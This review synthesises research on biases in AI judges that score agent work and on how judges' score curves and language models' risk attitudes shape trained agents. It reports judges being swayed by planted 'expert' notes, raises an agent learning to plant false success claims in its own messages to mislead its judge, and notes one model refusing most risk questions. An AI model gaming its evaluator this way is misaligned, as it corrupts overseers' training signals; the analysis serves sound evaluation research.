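*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve judge biases, including one close to the content effect. In *fallacy oversight*, a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. The paper's example is the answer that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, but the same rule would make 3.1 larger than 3.88.

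Lukassen and colleagues ran this test on eight typed decision models and seven language-model judges, using 500 mathematics and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer to make its reasoning nonsense while keeping its conclusion. A judge that attends to the reasoning should switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, switched only 62% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% for the five judges from 2026 and 88% to 99% for the decision models. After allowing for chance, only one 2026 judge (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and one decision model (Clef Flash) clearly missed more than 5% of the flaws.

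These results are good, but the test was easy. The rewriting prompt asked for reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible, and in one example the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. An agent's faulty step is more likely to be a misread date or a filter it forgot to apply. The judges could also have rejected the nonsense because it sounded odd, without following the logic. They often judged an answer less favorably when GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, even though the rewrite was supposed to keep the content intact.

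The test also covers only half of the content effect. Its conclusions are always true, so it can't show whether a judge would reject sound reasoning that leads to a surprising result. Testing that would require valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, as in Lampinen and colleagues' syllogisms. A judge with this bias could mark down an agent that correctly finds something unexpected, such as a phone case at a tenth of the usual price.

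### What else changes a verdict?

Lukassen and colleagues' wider audit helps show how large fallacy oversight is relative to other biases. It adapts nine biases from Ye and colleagues' catalogue and adds three tests. For each test, the researchers counted how often a verdict changed after an irrelevant change to the prompt, then subtracted how often it changed when they sent the original prompt twice. In the table, 30 means that the irrelevant change altered 30 more verdicts per 100 than resending the original prompt did. The last row gives the number of flaws that judges missed.

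| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 | Eight decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Fake citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
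| Nonsense reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2–10 | 1–12 |

The 2024 models that Huang and colleagues tested were very sensitive to order. That sensitivity has nearly disappeared in the 2026 judges, but they are still sensitive to presentation. The emotional rewrites come closest to a test of framing, because they are meant to give the same facts in different words. The 2026 judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it had an emotional tone. Some of that drop may be justified, since the two answers differed mainly in clarity and an angry rewrite can also be less clear. Judges also marked answers down for fake citations, which may be justified too if they recognised that a source was invented.

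An agent trained on such verdicts would probably learn to report its work in a neutral tone. That does no harm in itself, but the tone of a report can outweigh the quality of the work. A typical decision model chose the better answer 99% of the time when neither answer had an emotional tone, but only 42% of the time when the better answer had one.

Counting changed verdicts can also understate the effect on training. For tone, order, citations and claimed majorities, the typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. These shifts wouldn't affect an agent rewarded on the verdict, but they would change the reward if it were based on the probability, as it is with the robot detector RoboJev.

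### Judges that can check the work

Some developers give judges tools to run code, query a database or open the files that an agent left behind. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this direct evidence protects a judge from misleading descriptions of real agent trajectories. They looked for *confirmation bias*, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already expects. This bias overlaps with anchoring here because the judge sees somebody else's verdict before reaching its own.

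The experiment used four judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120B) and five datasets covering file management, databases, web research, command-line tasks and software repair. Each judge evaluated a trajectory three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and was confident that the agent had either met all the requirements or left some unmet. They always used the version that contradicted the judge's first majority verdict. The judge evaluated the trajectory three more times, and the researchers checked both majority verdicts against automatic tests of whether the agent had succeeded.

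The paper reports that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Across all five datasets, Opus 4.7 was the most affected judge, at about 38%. For individual pairs of judge and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software repair) to 77% (Qwen on databases, based on only 47 trajectories). Without the note, Opus was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3%. When the note appeared only where it contradicted the truth, Opus's accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet's fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. A judge's accuracy without the note is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a note can mislead it.

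On four of the five datasets, false reports of failure misled judges more than false reports of success. In the file tasks, for instance, false reports of failure overturned 50% of correct verdicts, while false reports of success overturned 18%. Software repair was the exception, perhaps because those trajectories contain passing tests that are hard to dismiss. Judges that tend to approve flawed work on their own can therefore still be easily persuaded to reject good work.

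Such a rejection can make training discourage behaviour that worked. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so that each success should get an advantage of +1. If a note makes the judge reject one of them, its advantage becomes −0.58. This could happen if a cheaper model screens every attempt first and passes its opinion to the main judge.

The wording and position of the note made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which of seven or nine kinds of error a failed trajectory contained, and the researchers measured what share of the unmarked kinds it added after reading a note. It added 46% to 65% of them when the note stated that the errors were present, and 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them. Notes attributed to a domain expert had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another language-model judge. Moving the strongest note from the judge's instructions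 to a message by the agent at the end of the trajectory reduced its effect from 77% to 43%. An agent could learn to plant such a claim only in its own messages, but it would benefit from claiming success, and this test used only claims of error.

### How the tool-using judges went wrong

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three language models compare each judge's investigation with and without the note. The panel sorted the failures into three types. In *over-trust*, the judge finds the right evidence and states the right conclusion, but then gives way to the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records into a database, wrote that it would defer to the expert, and marked the attempt as failed. In *hallucination*, the judge invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then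 decided that the real check must involve some other folder. In *under-investigation*, the judge stops too early. One agent had analysed a 12-row table that it had made up, while the real database held records of about 300,000 employees. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness, but after a note that all was well, it never counted them and gave 95.

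Over-trust made up 67% of the Sonnet judge's failures and 75% of the Opus judge's. These figures include ratings of qualities such as robustness as well as verdicts on success. For success alone, over-trust accounted for 46% of failures across all four judges and hallucination for 33%. Brown and colleagues attribute this to success being easier to check, so a judge has to make something up to agree with a false note. Investigating longer didn't help the Claude judges, whose verdicts changed slightly more often in longer investigations, although these may have been the harder cases.

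Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Sonnet:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that reviews "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

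The warning is free and prevented most of the damage, but it also removed more than half of the cases in which the note had corrected a wrong verdict. That loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of such corrections across the four judges came from a better investigation. In many of the others, the judge either deferred to a note that happened to be right or reinterpreted evidence it already had. The results for the warning and the distilled guidance probably overstate how well they work, since the researchers wrote both knowing that the misleading cue would be an earlier review.

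## How do language models value risky outcomes?

A judge that scores attempts on a scale has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one shopping agent saves its user $10 and another saves $20. If the second gets only a slightly higher score, a certain saving of $10 earns more reward on average than an even chance of saving $20 or nothing, so the scores favour caution. Most researchers studying how language models value such outcomes ask them to choose between gambles. Far fewer ask them to rate outcomes one at a time, which is closer to what a judge does, and the two methods have given quite different results.

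### How to measure an attitude to risk

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff over many repetitions. A 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10 tokens. Someone who is *risk-neutral* finds this gamble exactly as good as 10 tokens for certain, while someone who is *risk-averse* would accept less than 10 to avoid it. A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount that someone values as much as the gamble. Someone whose certainty equivalent for this gamble is 8 tokens is willing to give up 2 tokens on average for certainty.

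*Prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the theory behind their explanation of the disease problem. It gives each gain or loss x from the reference point a subjective value v:

v(x) = x^a for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^a for losses

The exponent a sets the curvature. Twenty tokens are worth twice as much as ten if a is 1, and less than twice as much if a is below 1, as in the earlier square-root example of lives saved, where a was 0.5. The multiplier λ measures *loss aversion*, and a value above 1 means a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

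Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for people were 0.88 for the exponent a and 2.25 for λ. With that exponent, the 20-token gamble has a certainty equivalent of about 9.1 tokens, compared with 5 tokens for an exponent of 0.5. With both estimates, a person would need an even chance of winning about $25 to accept an equal chance of losing $10. These calculations leave out the theory's claim that people also misjudge how much weight to give to probabilities.

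### Choices in the tests of 2025

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared the choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave the models each person's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked them to answer nine or ten lottery questions as that person would. GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the real respondents in all four cities, and o1-mini was more risk-averse in every city except Hong Kong.

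The gap was sometimes large. One Sydney question included an even chance of receiving 0.5 or 20, with an expected value of 10.25. The fitted risk attitudes imply that this gamble was worth about 7.3 to the Sydney respondents, 5.6 to o1-mini and 1.7 to GPT-4o. But the models were role-playing other people, so the results show how cautious they assumed those people to be. The prompt's instruction to weigh expected income against potential risks may also have encouraged caution.

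In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models to choose for themselves in invented scenarios. Each scenario had three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two points. Each had one version about gains and one about losses. Prospect theory predicts that the safe option will be less popular in the loss version.

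| Scenario | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The prediction held for sport and for the two military crises, failed for trade and mergers, and was badly wrong for careers. The sport result is weaker evidence because the two versions differ in more than wording. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead is valuable, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind and half a point is useless.

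Payne then rewrote the scenarios as pure mathematics and gave them to GPT-4o and o3. Both nearly always replied that they were indifferent between the options. When Payne required them to pick one, they took the sure option every time, in both the gain and loss versions.

In Payne's worded scenarios, the models that reasoned before answering were no less sensitive to the story than the others. That seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models ignore gain and loss wording. The results may differ because Payne's options all had the same expected value, so models could not choose between them by calculating it.

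Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted the formula above to the lottery choices of seven models. The exponents fell between 0.43 and 0.60, compared with 0.67 for people who took the same kind of test. A lower exponent means stronger curvature and so, taken alone, more caution about gains, although the paper describes the models' risk aversion as slightly weaker than people's. Loss aversion followed no pattern across the models. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.01, which would mean that losses hardly matter, to 4.00, compared with 2.63 for people.

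These parameters need careful reading because an exponent can always be fitted, even to a model that has no stable attitude to risk. For two of the seven models, the theory predicted choices too poorly for the numbers to mean much. The researchers also told the two reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values, which rules out the method that such models might otherwise use. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried many formulas on six small open models and found that none suited them all. The best formula predicted 94% of the choices of one instruction-tuned Llama model but only 60% of those of a reasoning model of the same size, where guessing would get about half right.

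### Newer models are closer to risk-neutral

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested newer models in November 2026 (*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, 2026). In their basic task, a model chose between the 20-token gamble and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times, fitted a curve to the answers, and took the certainty equivalent to be the sure amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

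The gamble has an expected value of 10, but the paper treats a fitted value of about 9.5 as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10 gets a fitted value halfway between the two. Both options have the same expected value at 10, so this behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected value and using certainty as the tie-breaker, as GPT-4o and o3 did in Payne's test.

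In another version of the task, the researchers told the model whether it was playing for itself, for a human or for another AI system. When it played for someone else, it had to estimate what they would prefer.

| Certainty equivalent, in tokens | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
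| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Most models were close to risk-neutral when they played for themselves. Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were clearly more cautious when they played for a human, which may matter for judges, since they usually evaluate work done on a person's behalf. People tend to be risk-averse, so this caution could reflect what the models believe about people rather than their own attitude to risk.

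Claude Opus 5 differed more from the other models in realistic scenarios. Its certainty equivalent was more than 20% below the expected value in six of 13 scenarios, while most other models stayed close to risk-neutral in almost all of them. In one scenario, a teachers' pension fund could take a guaranteed annual return or an even chance of earning 12% or 2%. When the guaranteed return was 6%, Opus 5 chose it, even though it wrote that the gamble averaged 7%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario.

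Another scenario is harder to interpret as a test of risk aversion. It offered the model a choice between the right to make 14 in every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 took the 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. A certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only if the model wants more of what is offered, and a model that prefers less autonomy will choose the 14 whatever its attitude to risk.

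Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the comparison. Its refusals give no certainty equivalent to compare with those of other models. It refused every time when playing for its own tokens and 69% of the time when playing for a human's. These refusals seem to be reactions to wording, though the paper describes them as extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first.

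### More stable, with one exception

Mikaelson and colleagues also changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and measured how far the certainty equivalent moved. Their figures show that Opus 5 was less stable than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, although the paper's text calls it substantially more stable. The figures are standard deviations and maximum shifts, so higher numbers mean less stability. When they repeated the same prompt, the standard deviation was 0.31 tokens for Opus 5 and below 0.04 for each of the others. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all eleven sure amounts in one prompt instead of in eleven separate prompts moved it by 1.46. Neither change affected the other three models.

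The researchers suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it, which gives the same answer however the question is phrased. In support of this, older GPT models came closer to neutrality when they could reason in writing or see all the offers together, both of which make calculating easier.

Arithmetic skill is only part of the explanation, though. In realistic scenarios, many older models calculated the expected value correctly but then chose a different option because of the story. Newer models more often ignore the story. Among choices that followed the expected value, the share of written explanations that didn't engage with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This is a large change, although written explanations may not reflect how a model decides.

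The models also become more risk-averse as the stakes rise. The researchers offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million and stated the expected value in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the shortfall grew from about 5% to 15%, and for Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. A test that uses only small sums would therefore understate how cautious these models are with large ones.

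### Ratings differ from choices

A judge that scores trajectories separately rates what happened in each one and never chooses between a gamble and a sure thing. How its ratings change with outcomes therefore matters more than the model's choices, and choice experiments may not reveal this relationship.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) measured how models rated monetary outcomes and how they made choices involving the same outcomes. For the ratings, they described a 50% chance of winning or losing a sum between £0.20 and £12 and asked the model how it would feel about winning or losing that sum, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). For the choices, the model picked between an even gamble and a sure amount. They ran each test 30 times per model, varying the selection or order of questions.

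Nine models with standard post-training rated each outcome in a separate prompt. The exponents fitted to their ratings ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the human estimate of 0.88, which comes from choices rather than ratings. With an exponent of 0.2, a gain ten times as large gets a rating only 1.6 times as high, compared with 7.6 times for an exponent of 0.88. Several models rated even a small win well towards the top of the scale.

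Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated the outcomes in two other versions of the test. In one, they saw their earlier ratings before giving each new one. In the other, they rated all 40 outcomes in a single prompt. The researchers repeated all three versions with rises and falls in a share price. The table gives the exponents for gains and then for losses.

| | Separate prompts | Earlier ratings in view | One joint prompt |
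|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gambles | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gambles | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, share prices | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, share prices | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

When amounts were rated together, the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. According to the fitted curves for Kimi, a £1 gain gets a rating of 18 and a £10 gain gets 29 when the model rates them separately. When it rates them together, they get about 5 and 42.

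When models rated gains and losses separately, they also gave gains more weight than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with fitted ratings of +38 for winning £1 and −13 for losing it. Seven other models showed the same pattern for all sums, and Llama 3.1 70B showed it for sums above about £2. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When models rated gains and losses together, the gap disappeared for GPT-5 nano and, in the gambling task, slightly reversed for Kimi.

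Training models to give agreeable replies could have inflated their ratings of gains. But a Llama model with no such training showed the same tendency in an earlier version of the test. Marks and Vollberg suggest the tendency may come from human language, which uses positive words more often than negative ones.

The models' choices showed neither the extreme flattening nor the extra weight on gains. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure option. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and seven of the nine were between 1.03 and 1.19. The highest estimate was for Llama 4 Maverick, but no version of the theory fitted that model's choices well.

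Marks and Vollberg point out that the models' ratings and choices may differ because a choice always puts two options side by side, while a rating may give the model nothing to compare with. Ratings also became nearly proportional when the model could compare outcomes. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models report one set of values and act on another. It may also apply to a judge that scores items separately, since that judge has nothing to compare each item with.

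This is a reason to expect joint scoring to give straighter scores, but it may help less with trajectories than with money. In 25 of its 30 joint runs on the gambling task, GPT-5 nano copied the amounts, rating a £12 win +12 and a £12 loss −12. Most trajectories contain no number for a judge to copy. Comparison seems to help even without copying, since ratings also became straighter when models answered one question at a time with their earlier ratings in view. But only two models took that test, and their runs varied widely.

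The larger limitation is that these ratings were of feelings about money, not of agents. Someone could reasonably say that winning £12 feels only slightly better than winning £6 and still give an agent that earned £12 twice as much credit as one that earned £6. A judge also usually has criteria to follow, which could make its scores more linear or curve them in a different way. The exponents therefore can't be applied directly to judges.

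The closest evidence from judges is the bunching of separate scores described earlier. A flattened curve could produce that pattern, but so could a habit of using only a few round numbers. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having a judge score trajectories that differ only in how much money the agent saved, first one at a time and then together.

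## What risk attitude would an agent learn from such scores?

Most training methods are risk-neutral about the score, meaning they push an agent towards whatever gets the highest score on average. But if the score isn't proportional to money, the agent can become cautious or reckless about money, even though nothing in the algorithm penalizes or rewards risk.

Economists describe a risk attitude with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number so that a person always prefers the option with the highest average number. For an agent that maximizes its average score, the score is the utility. The agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure outcome that earns the same score as the gamble's average. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, doesn't change the agent's choices, so its risk attitude comes from the curvature of the scores.

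### A gamble worth £6 on average

Take an even chance of saving £12 or nothing, and a judge that scores a saving of £x as x to the power r. The gamble's average score is half of 12 to the power r, which gives

certainty equivalent = £12 × 0.5^(1/r)

| Exponent r | Where the exponent comes from | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores proportional to money | £6.00 |
| 0.95 | Roughly what two models gave when rating outcomes together | £5.79 |
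| 0.88 | Tversky and Kahneman's estimate from people's choices | £5.46 |
| 0.37 | The highest exponent in nine models' separate ratings | £1.84 |
| 0.2 | Kimi K2.5's separate ratings of gains | £0.38 |

With an exponent of 0.2, the agent would take 50p for certain over a gamble worth £6 on average. Group-relative training, which compares attempts at the same task, would produce this caution step by step. In the next table, two attempts take a sure saving of £4 and two gamble on saving £12, and one of the gambles succeeds.

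| Attempt | Saving | Advantage if the score is the saving | Advantage if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £4 | −0.23 | +0.39 |
| Safe | £4 | −0.23 | +0.39 |
| Gamble, won | £12 | +1.61 | +0.91 |
| Gamble, lost | £0 | −1.15 | −1.69 |

When the score equals the saving, the two gambles have a combined advantage of +0.46, so training makes gambling more likely. With the curved score, their combined advantage is −0.79, so training makes gambling less likely.

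The judge's own choices between lotteries wouldn't reveal this. Kimi K2.5 nearly always takes a gamble with the higher expected value, although its separate ratings imply extreme caution. Marks and Vollberg tested whether the rating curves of Kimi and GPT-5 nano could predict the same models' choices. In the gambling task, the curves predicted better than formulas based only on money in just one of six conditions, and there they still didn't beat prospect theory fitted to each run separately. A developer who checked a judge with lottery questions could therefore find it close to risk-neutral and still end up with a cautious agent.

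### Losses and mixed bets

The same curvature has the opposite effect on losses. If a loss of £x scores −(x^0.2), a sure loss of £1 scores −1, while an even chance of losing £12 or nothing scores −0.82 on average. An agent that is £1 over budget would risk going £12 over for an even chance of getting back to budget, although the gamble costs £6 on average. It would prefer a sure loss to this gamble only if the sure loss were below £0.38.

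Whether the agent is cautious or reckless then depends on what the judge compares the result with. Paying £14 for a phone case is a saving of £6 if cases usually cost £20, but an overspend of £6 if the user hoped to spend £8. Describing the same task in two ways could therefore teach the agent opposite attitudes to risk.

Bets that can either win or lose also depend on how the judge weighs gains against losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave small wins of £0.20 to £2 an average rating of +0.76, where +1 is the top of the scale, and large losses of £6 to £12 an average of −0.51. An even chance of winning £1 or losing £10 loses £4.50 on average. With those ratings as scores, its average score is

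0.5 × 0.76 − 0.5 × 0.51 = +0.125

If doing nothing scores 0, an agent trained on these scores would learn to take the bet, even though every such bet with a win and a loss in these ranges loses at least £2 on average. Joint scoring might prevent this, since it removed the extra weight on gains for GPT-5 nano and Kimi. However, Marks and Vollberg tested Gemini only with separate prompts.

These calculations extrapolate from ratings of feelings about money and are not findings about trained agents. They also assume that the agent tries both options often enough to learn their average scores. They do show that a judge's score curve matters and that a developer would have to measure it on trajectories.

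### Yes-or-no verdicts and comparisons

A success detector has no curve to measure, but training on its verdicts still gives the agent a risk attitude. The average reward is the chance of passing, so it doesn't matter how far a result falls above or below the pass mark. That attitude depends on where the pass mark lies. The table shows the average reward for each option when an agent chooses between a sure saving of £5 and an even chance of saving £12.

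| How the judge scores a saving | Sure £5 | Even chance of £12 | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the money | 5 | 6 | The gamble |
| With exponent 0.95 | 4.61 | 5.30 | The gamble |
| With exponent 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.82 | The sure saving |
| Pass if it is at least £5 | 1 | 0.5 | The sure saving |
| Pass if it is at least £10 | 0 | 0.5 | The gamble |
| Win or lose against an attempt of the other kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

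With a pass mark of £10, the agent would give up the sure £5 for even a 1% chance of £10. With a pass mark of £5, it would keep the sure £5 rather than take a 50% chance of £1,000. A yes-or-no score can therefore produce extreme caution on one task and extreme recklessness on another.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to make AI systems cautious about money and other resources, points out that if only two total rewards are possible, any agent should maximize its chance of the higher one, whatever its attitude to risk. But many reward systems that appear to have only two values also reward correct formatting or penalize length. This brings back a trade-off because a longer answer, for example, may be more likely to pass but earn less when it does.

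Scoring by comparison can ignore the size of a gain. In the last row of the table, each option wins half the time, and raising the prize from £12 to £1,000 doesn't change that, because £12 already beats £5. If the chance of winning £1,000 falls to 40%, training favours the sure £5, although the gamble is worth £400 on average. An agent rewarded for its win rate learns to beat its other attempts often, regardless of the margin.

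A Bradley–Terry reward model can recover the size of a gain only if the judge is more confident about larger differences. Suppose a judge compares savings of £6, £7 and £12 equally often and picks the larger saving 95% of the time in every pair. The £7 saving wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores place it midway between the other two. An agent trained on those scores would be indifferent between a certain saving of £7 and an even chance of £6 or £12, although the gamble saves £9 on average. If the judge were less sure about £7 against £6 than about £12 against £7, the gaps between the scores would match the differences in savings more closely. Comparing finished trajectories may therefore rank them more accurately than scoring them separately, but still teach the agent the wrong risk attitude.

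### Judging a decision by its result

So far the judge has scored only what the agent achieved. A judge can also consider whether the agent decided well, but people find it hard to judge the two separately. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate the quality of thinking behind other people's decisions. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to +30, the students rated the decision to gamble +7.5 on average when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 lower when the gamble would have won (+9.3) than when it would have lost (+15.1).

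People can show this bias even when they believe outcomes shouldn't count. In another experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions, such as a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether the outcome should have mattered. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

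If the students' ratings were rewards, gambling on $300 would average 4.7 (80% of 7.5 plus 20% of −6.5), and taking the $200 would average about 10.5. An agent would learn to take the $200, although the gamble is worth $240 on average. Outcome bias is only part of the reason, since the students also seem to have preferred the certain prize.

Baron and Hershey note that a result can be good evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. An agent rewarded for how sensible its decisions looked would have such a motive, because overstating the odds it had faced could raise its reward.

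It matters for training whether a judge scores the result, scores the decision given what the agent knew, or marks down a gamble even though it paid off. The table applies these three ways of scoring to a choice between the even chance of £12 and a sure £5. It also includes a judge that tries to score the decision but shows outcome bias.

| What the judge scores | Gamble wins | Gamble loses | Average for the gamble | Sure £5 |
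|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result | 12 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| The decision | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| The result, minus 4 for a gamble that paid off | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| The decision, plus or minus 2 for the result | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Scoring the result and scoring the decision lead to the same policy, because good and bad luck average out over many attempts, but learning from results takes longer because they are noisier. Over many attempts, marking down lucky wins counts the risk twice, because the gambles that lose already lower the average score. The agent therefore learns to avoid some gambles worth taking, even though each markdown seems fair on its own because the agent might easily have lost.

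Outcome bias averages out in the last row because wins and losses are equally common, but at other odds it distorts the average score. A 10% chance of £100 is worth £10 on average, but a judge that adds 2 for a win and subtracts 2 for a loss would give it an average score of 8.4. A gamble with a 90% chance of success would score 1.6 too high on average. An agent trained on these scores would learn to avoid long shots and favour bets that usually succeed, even though the judge's bias is the same size for wins and losses.

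Scoring the decision avoids these problems, but the judge must know the odds. Forethought proposes a training exercise with known odds. Developers offer an AI system a choice such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, reward whichever choice fits the risk attitude they want, and only then run the lottery. According to the proposal, this works accurately only if developers know what probabilities the system assigns to the outcomes. Judges often lack the odds in practical tasks. The judge of a shopping agent, for example, rarely knows how likely a discount code was to work.

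### Have researchers tested judges for outcome bias?

Some experiments come close to testing whether judges mistake good luck for a good decision. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had judges score 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories, first seeing only the history up to each action, then also its immediate effect, and then, in stages, the rest of the trajectory. It measured how far each action's rank changed as the judges saw more. In one task, seeing the whole trajectory helped a judge called JEV recognize that heating a mug depended on earlier steps, which is a legitimate use of hindsight. The judges were scoring progress towards the goal, so a change in rank doesn't show that they mistook luck for good judgment.

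*trajectory-judge* (2026) tests whether judges notice faults in how an agent worked when those faults leave its final reply unchanged. It cites earlier work in mathematics, where models trained on feedback about their final answers could make about as few final errors as models trained on feedback about each step. Getting the steps right, however, required feedback on the steps. The recent judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested usually rejected a correct answer with nonsense reasoning, so they don't look only at results. That doesn't show whether they would fairly judge a sensible gamble that lost, because nonsense reasoning is wrong whatever the outcome.

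None of these tests varies luck alone. A direct test would give a judge pairs of trajectories in which the agent has the same information and makes the same choice, but a discount code works in one and fails in the other. The test would state the odds and have the judge score the decision in each trajectory. Varying the odds would show whether the judge penalizes long shots, and requesting a separate score for the result would show whether it can distinguish a good decision from a good result.

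### Training that sets a risk attitude on purpose

Forethought wants AI systems to be risk-averse for safety reasons. A system with harmful goals might then prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt to seize power. The proposal recommends a utility function with *constant absolute risk aversion*, which means that the system's attitude to a gamble doesn't change as it gets richer:

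u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars, and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α at 0.01, an even chance of $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38.

Curved scores from a judge would be a poor substitute for Forethought's function. Under that function, the system would accept a sure loss of up to $62 to avoid an even chance of losing $100. Under a score with an exponent of 0.2, an agent would take that gamble rather than accept a sure loss of more than about $3. The agent would be cautious with gains but reckless with losses, and Forethought is trying to prevent that recklessness.

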